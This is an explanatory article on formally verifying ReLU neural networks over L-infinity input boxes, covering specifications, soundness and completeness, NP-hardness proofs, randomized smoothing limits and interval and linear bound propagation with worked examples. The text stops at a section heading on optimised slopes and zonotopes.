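# Verifying neural networks over large L-infinity input regions

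## What it means to verify a network over a box of inputs

Neural network verification means using a program to prove that a neural network satisfies a stated property on every input in a given region. It is a branch of formal verification, which proves mathematical statements about software and hardware. Testing checks the network's answers on only a finite number of inputs. The region is most often an L-infinity ball, a box in which each input value can vary independently by up to a fixed amount in either direction. A small box around a photograph contains versions of it with slightly changed pixels, while a box around the normal readings of sensors can contain every input a controller will receive in service.

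### The network, the box and the specification

Most work on verification concerns feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network takes a list of n numbers, x, and passes it through a sequence of layers. Layer i multiplies the output of the layer before it by a matrix of weights W_i, adds a vector of biases b_i, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each of the resulting numbers:

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), starting from z_0 = x.

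The most common choice of σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU. The weights and biases are fixed after training, so the network is a deterministic function f from n numbers to m numbers. In a classifier, each output is the score of one class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

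The L-infinity ball of radius ε around a centre c contains every x for which |x_i − c_i| ≤ ε in all n coordinates. In two dimensions it is a square with sides of length 2ε, in three a cube, and in n dimensions a hypercube with 2^n corners. Many specifications give each coordinate its own radius, which produces a box with sides parallel to the axes. Researchers loosely call both shapes L-infinity regions.

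A specification pairs an input region X with a condition on the output. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) represents the condition as a set Y, so the claim to verify is that if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y. For a classifier and an image of class k, Y contains the outputs in which class k scores higher than every other class.

Engineers write specifications in a common file format, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two inequalities for each input value, which set the sides of the box, and one more for the output. The file describes a counterexample, so it states the negation of the desired output condition. For instance, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 values. The box therefore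 needs 6,144 inequalities, and the negated condition is that at least one of the nine wrong classes scores as high as the right one. If no input satisfies all these conditions, the property holds.

### Three verdicts, and a network small enough to solve by hand

A verifier takes a network and a specification and returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the property holds everywhere in the region. "Falsified" means the property fails for at least one input in the region, which the verifier supplies. "Unknown" means the verifier reached no conclusion, either because its method was too coarse or because it ran out of time.

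A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for a property that is false. It is complete if it decides every instance when it has enough time. Liu and colleagues split completeness into two requirements, that the program never returns "unknown" and that every violation it reports is real. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, because they replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. Others aim for both soundness and completeness. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is complete for ReLU networks according to its developers, who write in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that it always reaches a true or false result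 "given enough time". Every instance in the competition has a time limit, so even a complete verifier can run out of time before it decides an instance.

The competition has run every year since 2020, and its scoring shows how much the field cares about soundness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation. This is reasonable because anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but can't confirm a proof that way.

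A small network makes the definitions concrete. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The hidden neurons are the same as in the first layer of a worked example in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023). The property is that f(x) stays above 0 for all x1 and x2 between −ε and ε, which is the box of radius ε around the origin.

Here one can find the exact answer with a pencil. Each ReLU equals either zero or its own input, whichever is larger, so the sum of the two is the largest of the four possible combinations:

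ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1).

Within the box none of the four terms can exceed 2ε, and the sum reaches 2ε along the whole edge where x1 = ε. The smallest value of f is therefore 3 − 2ε, and the property holds exactly when ε is below 1.5. At ε = 1.6 the corner (1.6, 1.6) is a counterexample, because the hidden neurons output 3.2 and 0, which gives f = −0.2. The maximal safe radius, Kwiatkowska and Zhang's term for the distance from the centre of the ball to the nearest point where the decision changes, is 1.5 here.

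A sound verifier may return "verified" or "unknown" for this network at ε = 1.4, but it must never return "verified" at 1.6. A complete verifier decides both cases. At exactly 1.5 the smallest value of f is 0, so the strict inequality just fails, and a rounding error could change the result. Roy and colleagues note that verifiers often treat a network as a function on real numbers although it runs in finite-precision arithmetic. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues re-ran the submitted counterexamples in one fixed software environment and allowed no tolerance on the input region. A counterexample that missed the output condition by up to 0.0001 still earned its points, but it could not overturn another tool's proof.

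### Where the problem came from

The first formal proofs about neural networks covered an entire operating range. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella studied a network that predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. The network had three hidden neurons, with a smooth S-shaped activation function instead of the ReLU. They gave each input an interval, which made the region a six-dimensional box, and asked whether the output stayed between two safety thresholds for every point in it. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls this contribution seminal.

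Their program, NEVER, enclosed the activation function in coarse steps and passed the result to a constraint solver. If the solver found no way for the enclosed network to leave the safe range, the real network could not leave it either. Otherwise, NEVER tried the solver's input on the real network, and if that input caused no violation there, it made the steps finer and started again. All the positions in the training data lay within 0.35 metres of the origin. NEVER found inputs that pushed the prediction beyond 0.55 metres and proved that no input could push it beyond 0.575 metres. Each of these runs took less than seven seconds of processor time.

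The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) pointed out that keeping a network's output within a range doesn't require a proof, because a line of code after the network can clamp the output. A clamped prediction can still be badly wrong, though. The post considered "local safety", a notion from the pair's 2011 follow-up paper, more promising. As the post read it, local safety requires an input close to a training example to produce an output close to that example's output.

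That notion soon became important for image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would alter a network's prediction. For every network and sample they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. The altered images became known as adversarial examples.

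Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change by its Euclidean length. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the box by instead limiting the change to any single value to at most ε. The set of all changes within this limit is an L-infinity ball. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255 and discards anything finer, so they argued that a classifier should not respond differently when every value changes by less than that step. They also gave a fast attack within the box, which computes the gradient of the network's training loss with respect to the input and moves every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this attack with ε = 0.25 (on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white) raised the error of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%.

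Local robustness comes from this line of work. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) call it the most widely studied property. A network is locally robust at an image if it predicts the correct class everywhere in a ball around that image. Each image needs its own proof. A property over a whole operating range, such as the one for the robot arm, has no central example. Vorobyov and Ilyushin mention a comparable case in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, where the specifications refer to physical variables.

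Verifying local robustness and verifying a network over an operating range are formally the same problem with different boxes, but they differ in how the correct output is specified. For local robustness, the label of the image at the centre is applied to the whole ball, on the assumption that the ball is too small to contain an image with a different correct label. For an operating range, someone who knows the machine has to state which outputs are acceptable everywhere in the range.

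### Why passing tests does not settle the question

Each test checks a single point, but the claim covers every point in the box. A box of real numbers contains infinitely many points, and even the images that a computer can store are too many to test. A common radius for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which lets each of the 3,072 values move by up to 8 steps in either direction. Each value then has up to 17 choices, so the box contains up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. This is an upper limit because values near 0 or 255 have less room to move. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attacks clip their results to the valid range.

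Random tests do support a statistical claim. If a million random images from the box all pass, we can be 95% confident that the share of failures is below about three in a million. In a box of 10^3780 images, that still leaves room for more than 10^3774 failures. Pulina and Tacchella also noted in 2010 that sampling gives only a probabilistic guarantee. They cross-validated the network for their robot arm by training it repeatedly, leaving out one example each time, and the largest error on the omitted example was 0.123 metres. Yet at one input the verifier found, the network predicted 0.484 metres where the simulator gave 0.17, an error of more than 0.3 metres.

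Random tests can also miss violations in the two-input network near its threshold. At ε = 1.51, the property fails on only about 0.33% of the box, so 100 random tests would all pass about 72% of the time.

Random tests are even weaker in high dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the reason for a single linear neuron. If the n weights have average magnitude m, an attack that moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the neuron's value by εmn. Random changes mostly cancel, and their expected effect is zero. If all 3,072 weights have the same magnitude, the chance that a random point in the box produces even half of the worst-case change is below 10^−166, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms.

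Experiments on real networks are consistent with this. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, and the network still got 51% right. It got none right on adversarial examples with distortions about a sixteenth as large. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that training on random points from the box does little to prevent adversarial examples, and they trained a network that way as a control. It misclassified 90.4% of the images from their gradient attack, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

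A directed attack can find failures that random tests miss. But as with random tests, finding no failures doesn't prove that none exist, because the attack may have searched in the wrong place.

### Three senses of "large"

People who ask for verification over "large" regions may mean any of three quantities, and a box can be large in one and tiny in another.

The simplest measure of a region's size is its radius. At a radius of 8/255, each colour value can move by about 3% of its full range. This is eight times the step size in the precision argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, so that argument cannot justify it. If anything justifies this radius, it is that people still see the same object. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues defended the much larger radius of 0.25 on the grounds that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

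The corners of the box lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√n from its centre, where n is the number of inputs, so they are farther out in higher dimensions even when ε is the same. With ε = 8/255, this distance is about 0.04 for two inputs and about 1.74 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The latter is roughly the distance an image moves when three of its values switch from fully dark to fully bright.

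Coverage is the share of realistic inputs that fall inside the verified region. Nearly all of the roughly 10^7398 possible 8-bit images of CIFAR-10 size are noise that no camera would record, so it is not very informative that a box of radius 8/255 holds at most about one in 10^3618 of them. It is more useful to ask whether verified boxes around known images contain new ones, and the evidence suggests that they do not. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) found the verified regions too small to contain images from the test set. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) similarly describes such a neighbourhood as covering only "a tiny convex region" of the input data. The 2022 paper proposes defining the region by which neurons are active instead of by distance from an example, and with that definition it could verify a region of the input space that captures 84% of the MNIST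 data.

The robot arm's box provides better coverage, despite having only six dimensions. It included every combination of joint angles in the stated ranges, whereas a proof for one photograph, in 3,072 dimensions, provides almost no information about the next photograph.

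## Why L-infinity boxes are tractable, and what stays hard

Several steps of verification take little computation over an L-infinity box, because its shape lets a short formula or a standard solver carry them out. Most of the remaining computation comes from the ReLUs, and the box's shape does little to reduce it.

### Four properties of a box

The coordinates of an input can vary independently in a box but not in a Euclidean ball, where moving one coordinate by the full radius means all the others must stay at their centre values.

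Because the coordinates in an L-infinity box vary independently, there is a simple formula for the maximum of a linear function. Let δ be the change from the centre of a box of radius ε, and let w be the weights. The sum w·δ = w_1δ_1 + … + w_nδ_n is largest when every δ_i has size ε and the same sign as w_i, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on a linear neuron. The maximum is therefore ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For w = (3, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1, the best change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which gives 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6. In a Euclidean ball of the same radius, the best change points along w, and the maximum is ε‖w‖₂ = 0.1 × √14, or about 0.37.

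Both formulas are cases of a general rule about dual norms. If the region limits the p-norm of δ to ε, the maximum of w·δ is ε times the q-norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. L-infinity therefore pairs with L1, and the Euclidean norm pairs with itself. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses both pairings to bound the output of smooth networks. The network's gradient at the centre, ∇f, contributes ε‖∇f‖₂ to the bound over a Euclidean ball and ‖D∇f‖₁ to the bound over a box, where D is a diagonal matrix with the radius of each coordinate, so the sides of the box can have different lengths.

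The inequalities that define a box are also linear. A linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, can therefore take the box as it stands, and algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). A ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. A mixed-integer linear program can choose between them with a variable b that must be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, write y = ReLU(z) as

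z = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ U(1 − b), s ≤ Lb,

where z is known to lie between −L and U. If b = 0, then s must be 0 and y equals z, so the neuron is active. If b = 1, then y must be 0 and the neuron is inactive. The encoding needs finite values for L and U at every neuron, and Sälzer and Lange point out that these are guaranteed to exist only if the specification bounds every input. A box always does.

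The two-input network f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) illustrates the encoding. Both hidden neurons have weights of size 1, so the formula for linear functions bounds their inputs between −2ε and 2ε. At ε = 1.4, the solver can set L = U = 2.8 for both. The two variables b have four possible settings, and each leaves a linear program over part of the box. When both neurons are inactive, f equals 3. In each of the other three cases, the smallest value of f is 0.2. The exact minimum over the box is therefore 0.2, so the property f(x) > 0 holds throughout.

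Finally, splitting a box along an axis gives two smaller boxes, and the same formulas apply to both. Branch and bound, which keeps splitting an undecided problem until it can decide every part, relies on this.

### How other regions compare

The table compares the box with three other regions that researchers use for robustness. An L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to ε. A few-pixel region lets an attacker change at most k values. Each of those changes is limited to ε here so that the numbers are comparable, although few-pixel attacks often allow any valid pixel value.

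| Region | Independent coordinates | Largest w·δ for w = (3, −1, 2), ε = 0.1 | Constraints | Result of an axis cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Yes | ε‖w‖₁ = 0.6 | 2n linear inequalities | Two boxes |
| Euclidean ball | No | ε‖w‖₂ ≈ 0.37 | One quadratic inequality | Two parts of a ball |
| L1 ball | No | ε × largest absolute weight = 0.3 | 2n + 1 linear inequalities with n extra variables | Two parts of an L1 ball |
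| At most k changed values | No | ε × sum of the k largest absolute weights = 0.5 for k = 2 | Linear inequalities with n extra variables that must be 0 or 1 | Two non-convex parts |

All four regions have a simple formula for the maximum of a linear function, so that formula alone does not distinguish the box. Linear solvers can also handle the L1 ball. It has 2^n faces, but adding a variable for the size of each change avoids listing them. The Euclidean ball is curved, so it needs a solver that accepts quadratic constraints.

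This affected early exact verifiers such as *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), Reluplex can find the smallest adversarial change in the L-infinity norm, and in the L1 norm with an extension, but does not easily generalise to other norms.

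The few-pixel region is the most awkward of the four because it isn't convex. Suppose only one pixel may change. If one image differs from the original in its first pixel and another differs in its second, the image halfway between them differs in both, so it lies outside the region. The region is a union of many low-dimensional boxes, one for each choice of pixels. An attacker who may change 5 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image can choose them in about 9.3 trillion ways.

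For the same radius, the L1 ball lies inside the Euclidean ball, which lies inside the box. A proof for the box therefore covers both balls, but the property may fail in a corner of the box that neither ball contains. These corners make up most of the box's volume in high dimensions. With ten inputs, for example, the Euclidean ball fills only about 0.25% of the box. Whether real disturbances reach the corners is a separate question about the specification.

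### Exact verification is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a box contains a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in their proof.

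One flaw was that Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that its coordinates need only a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear and we can use a linear program to look for a counterexample, as in the four cases above.

Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. Verifying a network with 20 ReLUs takes at most 2^20 (about a million) linear programs.

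The other half of the proof shows that a fast verifier could solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses this construction. Ladner and colleagues describe how a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs. The input region is an L-infinity ball of radius 1/2 around the point whose coordinates are all 1/2. Each of its 2^v corners represents one assignment, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

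Sälzer and Lange's formulas give a network of this size. The first output checks the clauses:

y1 = 1 − Σ ReLU(1 − (sum of the clause's three terms)),

where the sum runs over all clauses and a term is x_i for a plain variable and 1 − x_i for a negated one. At a corner, a true clause contributes 0 and a false clause contributes 1. So y1 equals 1 if every clause is true and is at most 0 otherwise.

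The second output rules out inputs that are not corners:

y2 = v/2 − Σ (ReLU(1/2 − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − 1/2)).

The two ReLUs for each variable x_i add up to its distance from 1/2, which reaches 1/2 only when x_i is 0 or 1. So y2 is 0 at the corners and positive everywhere else. A counterexample must satisfy y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, so it must be a corner that makes the whole formula true.

For the formula "(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C)", the corner (1, 0, 0), where only A is true, makes both clauses true. It gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, so it is a counterexample. The corner (1, 0, 1) makes the second clause false and gives y1 = 0. The centre (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) represents no assignment. It also gives y1 = 1, but its y2 is 1.5, so the specification excludes it.

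Katz and colleagues had tried to exclude such points with a different pair of ReLUs. They required ReLU(η − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + η) to lie between 0 and a small number η, assuming that only values of x near 0 or 1 would pass. But Sälzer and Lange pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 passes. At x = 1/2, for example, the sum is 0. Katz and colleagues later corrected this step in an extended version of their paper.

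Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that verification remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output when the input region is a box. It also remains NP-hard when all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers, such as −1, 0 and 1.

These results rule out an algorithm that decides every instance in polynomial time, unless P = NP, but they don't imply that a typical instance is slow. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, which have 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of active and inactive neurons. They still proved several properties, because the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. However, Weng and colleagues note that verifying a network of this size at a single data point can take a few hours.

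The practical purpose of SAT ReLU is to make bugs in verifiers easier to catch. Its organiser generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables each, so the correct verdicts are known in advance.

### Approximation and low dimensions

A verifier that can't find the maximal safe radius might still return a smaller radius that it can prove safe. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the maximal one, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. Their proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible.

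The theorem applies to L1 balls, so it does not establish the same limit for boxes. It is also a worst-case result. On small networks where Reluplex could compute the exact radius, Weng and colleagues' own fast methods found safe radii only two to three times smaller and ran more than 10,000 times faster.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

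This applies to boxes as well. A network without biases outputs 0 at the origin, so its maximum over a box around the origin is at least 0. An algorithm that approximates this maximum within a guaranteed factor would have to return 0 if the maximum is 0 and a positive number otherwise. It would then decide whether the output is positive anywhere in the box, which is NP-hard. A fast method can still return a valid upper bound on the output, but it can't guarantee for every network that the bound is within a fixed factor of the maximum.

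Controllers often have few inputs (ACAS Xu has five), so a method that was fast in low dimensions would be valuable. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, and a verifier can list them all and solve a linear program on each. With ℓ layers, including the output layer, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs, the number of regions is at most of the order of n^((ℓ−1)d). This approach takes polynomial time for fixed ℓ and d, but the exponent is a problem in practice. Six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five inputs give a bound of 50^30, or about 10^51. This is far below 2^300, the number of on/off patterns of the 300 hidden neurons, but still too many regions to list.

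This growth is probably unavoidable. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. This is strong evidence that no algorithm has a running time equal to some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, holds that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. If it is true, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d when the number of layers is fixed, so listing all the regions is essentially optimal in the worst case.

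Their proof encodes a search for a clique, a group of nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other. The nodes have k colours, and the clique must contain one node of each. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a node of that colour. Froese and colleagues number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum. Neurons that receive the sum of two inputs can then detect whether an edge connects the selected nodes. The network's maximum is k + k(k−1)/2 if the graph contains such a clique and at least 1 lower if it doesn't.

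The question concerns all possible inputs, but for networks without biases it is just as hard when the inputs are restricted to a box around the origin. If the output of such a network is positive at x, it is also positive at every positive multiple of x, however small, so every box around the origin contains an input with a positive output. Froese and colleagues' result for networks with one hidden layer holds when there are no biases.

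They also proved that the problem is NP-hard for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. Having few inputs therefore helps only when the network is also shallow, and even then the computation required rises steeply with each additional input.

### Methods for which the box is the difficult shape

A box is less convenient than a ball for methods that measure Euclidean distance. One example is a bound based on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. The output therefore rises by at most Lε over a Euclidean ball of radius ε. The corners of an n-dimensional box with half-width ε are ε√n from its centre, so Entesari and Fazlyab's bound becomes Lε√n over the box.

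How loose the bound is depends on the weights. For the linear function with w = (3, −1, 2), L is √14 and the bound is 0.65, close to the exact 0.6. If only one of the 3,072 weights of a linear function on CIFAR-10 images were non-zero, the bound would be too large by a factor of √3072, or about 55. Entesari and Fazlyab also use curvature to tighten their bounds, but moving from a ball to a box multiplies the curvature term by n and the term for changes in curvature by n^(3/2).

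Randomized smoothing has the same problem. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, which predicts the class that the original would choose most often if one added random noise to the input. The noise is usually Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If the most likely class has probability at least p_A, the smoothed prediction stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

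r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.977, the radius is about 1.

The formula holds for any classifier and needs only its predictions, so smoothing avoids analyzing individual ReLUs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes several drawbacks. One has to estimate p_A from samples, usually by running the network on 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each input, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Classifiers trained without noise also tend to change their predictions when noise is added, so their certified radii are small.

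The largest box inside a Euclidean ball of radius r has its corners on the surface of the ball, so its L-infinity radius is r/√d, where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, a guarantee over a ball of radius 1 therefore covers a box of radius only about 4.6/255. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the box's radius is about 0.66/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit colour value.

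To cover the common CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, smoothing needs an r of about 1.74. With σ = 0.5, p_A must then be at least 0.99975. Establishing that bound with 99.9% confidence would take about 27,000 noisy copies, even if they all received the same prediction.

No formula that uses only p_A can recover the loss. Suppose the original classifier adds up the coordinates and changes its prediction when the sum crosses a threshold. For any p_A, one can choose the threshold so that the smoothed prediction changes exactly at Euclidean distance r in the direction of a corner, where each coordinate has moved by r/√d. A guarantee based only on p_A must also hold for this classifier, so it cannot cover a larger box.

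More noise increases r, but the noise needed for a box of fixed radius grows with √d. With p_A = 0.99, a box radius of 8/255 and pixel values between 0 and 1, σ must be about 0.75 for CIFAR-10 and about 5.2 for a 224 × 224 colour image. At the larger size, the noise would hide the image, and a classifier could hardly reach p_A = 0.99.

A similar limit applies to other noise distributions if the noise is independent across coordinates and has the same finite variance σ² in each. The average of the d noise values has a standard deviation of σ/√d, while moving to the corner of the box where every coordinate increases by ε shifts the average by ε. In high dimensions, a classifier that uses only the average can therefore detect a very small ε. This argument does not rule out guarantees that use more information about the network than p_A.

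Lin and colleagues' 2026 method speeds up smoothing by replacing most of the noisy runs with a formula for the approximate distribution of the network's outputs. It ran up to 494 times faster on small devices, but the radius is still Euclidean, so converting it to a box still means dividing it by √d.

The faster method also has a weaker basis for its guarantee. Lin and colleagues argue theoretically that their radii remain valid, but their method treats most of the network as linear near the input and then samples from an approximate distribution. The confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for the error from these approximations.

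## Bounding the output, and why the bounds loosen as the box grows

Because exact verification is NP-hard, fast verifiers compute a range that is certain to contain the network's output but may be wider than the true one. The looser this range is, the more often the verifier returns "unknown".

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one interval for each neuron and goes through the network once, from input to output. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, describe each interval by its centre c and its radius r. An affine layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

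c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a single neuron and a box of radius ε, r′ is the familiar ε‖w‖₁. A ReLU never decreases, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval, and [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. All of this costs about as much as running the network one more time.

In the two-input network f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), both hidden neurons have inputs between −2ε and 2ε. After the ReLUs, both lie between 0 and 2ε. The last layer subtracts them from 3, so IBP gives

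f ≥ 3 − 2ε − 2ε = 3 − 4ε.

This proves that f is positive only for ε below 0.75, which is half the true limit of 1.5.

The interval for each hidden neuron is exact, but adding the intervals makes the output bound loose. The first neuron reaches 2ε only at the corner (ε, ε), and the second only at (ε, −ε). No input brings both neurons to 2ε, but the intervals don't record that both depend on x1 and x2.

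The same loss can be seen geometrically. The first layer turns the input square by 45 degrees and stretches it, so the possible pairs of hidden neuron values form a diamond. IBP encloses this diamond in an upright square with twice its area. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) illustrates this "wrapping effect" with a square that is repeatedly rotated by 45 degrees. Each new enclosure is √2 times as wide as the last. After ten rotations, the real square is upright and still its original size, but the enclosure is 32 times as wide.

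Mao and colleagues calculated how loose IBP's bounds are for networks without activation functions. With two weight matrices, the exact radius of the output is |W₂W₁|ε, whereas IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. For example, if we remove the ReLUs from the two-input network, x2 cancels and f is 3 − 2·x1. The exact radius is 2ε, but IBP still gives 4ε.

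The ratio of the two radii, called the tightness, is 1/2 in this example. In a newly initialised network without activation functions, it falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. It falls with width because a sum of d random terms with mixed signs grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. With 100 hidden neurons and normally distributed weights, the tightness is about 1/8 after two layers.

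Such losses can prevent a proof of robustness. In a small classifier that Mao and colleagues use as an illustration, the right class outscores the wrong one by at least 0.3 everywhere on the box from −1 to 1 in both inputs. The IBP bound allows the wrong class to lead by 0.6, so it can't prove that the classifier is robust.

### Bounds that are linear in the inputs

A verifier can preserve cancellations by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of two numbers. Affine layers then add no error. Neither do stable neurons, whose ReLU is linear over the region because its input never changes sign there. Only unstable neurons, whose input bounds satisfy l < 0 < u, need a relaxation.

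The tightest convex relaxation of a single unstable neuron y = ReLU(z) is a triangle with three sides:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). It is farthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For l = −2 and u = 2 the gap is 1, and for l = −1 and u = 3 it is 0.75.

A linear program can combine the triangles of all the neurons, but this becomes slow for large networks. CROWN and DeepPoly avoid the linear program by keeping only one lower line per neuron, y ≥ αz. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) notes that the two methods are mathematically identical. The usual rule sets α to 0 if u ≤ −l and to 1 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the upper and lower lines.

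The method then works backwards from the output. For a lower bound on f in the two-input network, the steps are:

1. Bound the inputs of the hidden neurons. Both z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 lie between −2ε and 2ε, so both neurons are unstable.
2. Write the output in terms of the last hidden layer: f = 3 − y1 − y2. Both coefficients are negative, so a lower bound on f needs upper bounds on y1 and y2.
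3. Replace each y by its upper line, which here is z/2 + ε. This gives f ≥ 3 − 2ε − z1/2 − z2/2.
4. Replace z1 and z2 by their formulas. The two x2 terms cancel, which leaves f ≥ 3 − 2ε − x1.
5. Take the worst case over the box. Since x1 is at most ε, f ≥ 3 − 3ε.

This proves the property for ε below 1, while IBP proves it only for ε below 0.75. The bound is still loose because of the upper lines. At the corner (ε, ε), z2 and its ReLU are both 0, but the upper line allows the ReLU to be as large as ε.

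A deeper network needs more rounds of steps 3 and 4. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how Luna, a verifier component, carries them out. Luna stores the current bound as a matrix of coefficients A and a constant β. Going back through an affine layer with weights W and bias b, it adds Ab to β and then replaces A by AW. To compute a lower bound, it replaces each unstable ReLU with the lower line if the coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. At the input, the bound is a linear function of x, and its minimum over the box is its value at the centre minus ε‖A‖₁.

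The lines at each ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier must bound every hidden layer before it can bound the output. Luna first runs IBP to find the neurons that might be unstable. It then tightens their bounds by running a separate backward pass from each layer that contains them. The total work therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth. A variant called CROWN-IBP needs less computation because it uses the IBP bounds for the hidden layers and runs only the final backward pass, but its bounds are looser.

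### Optimised slopes and zonotopes

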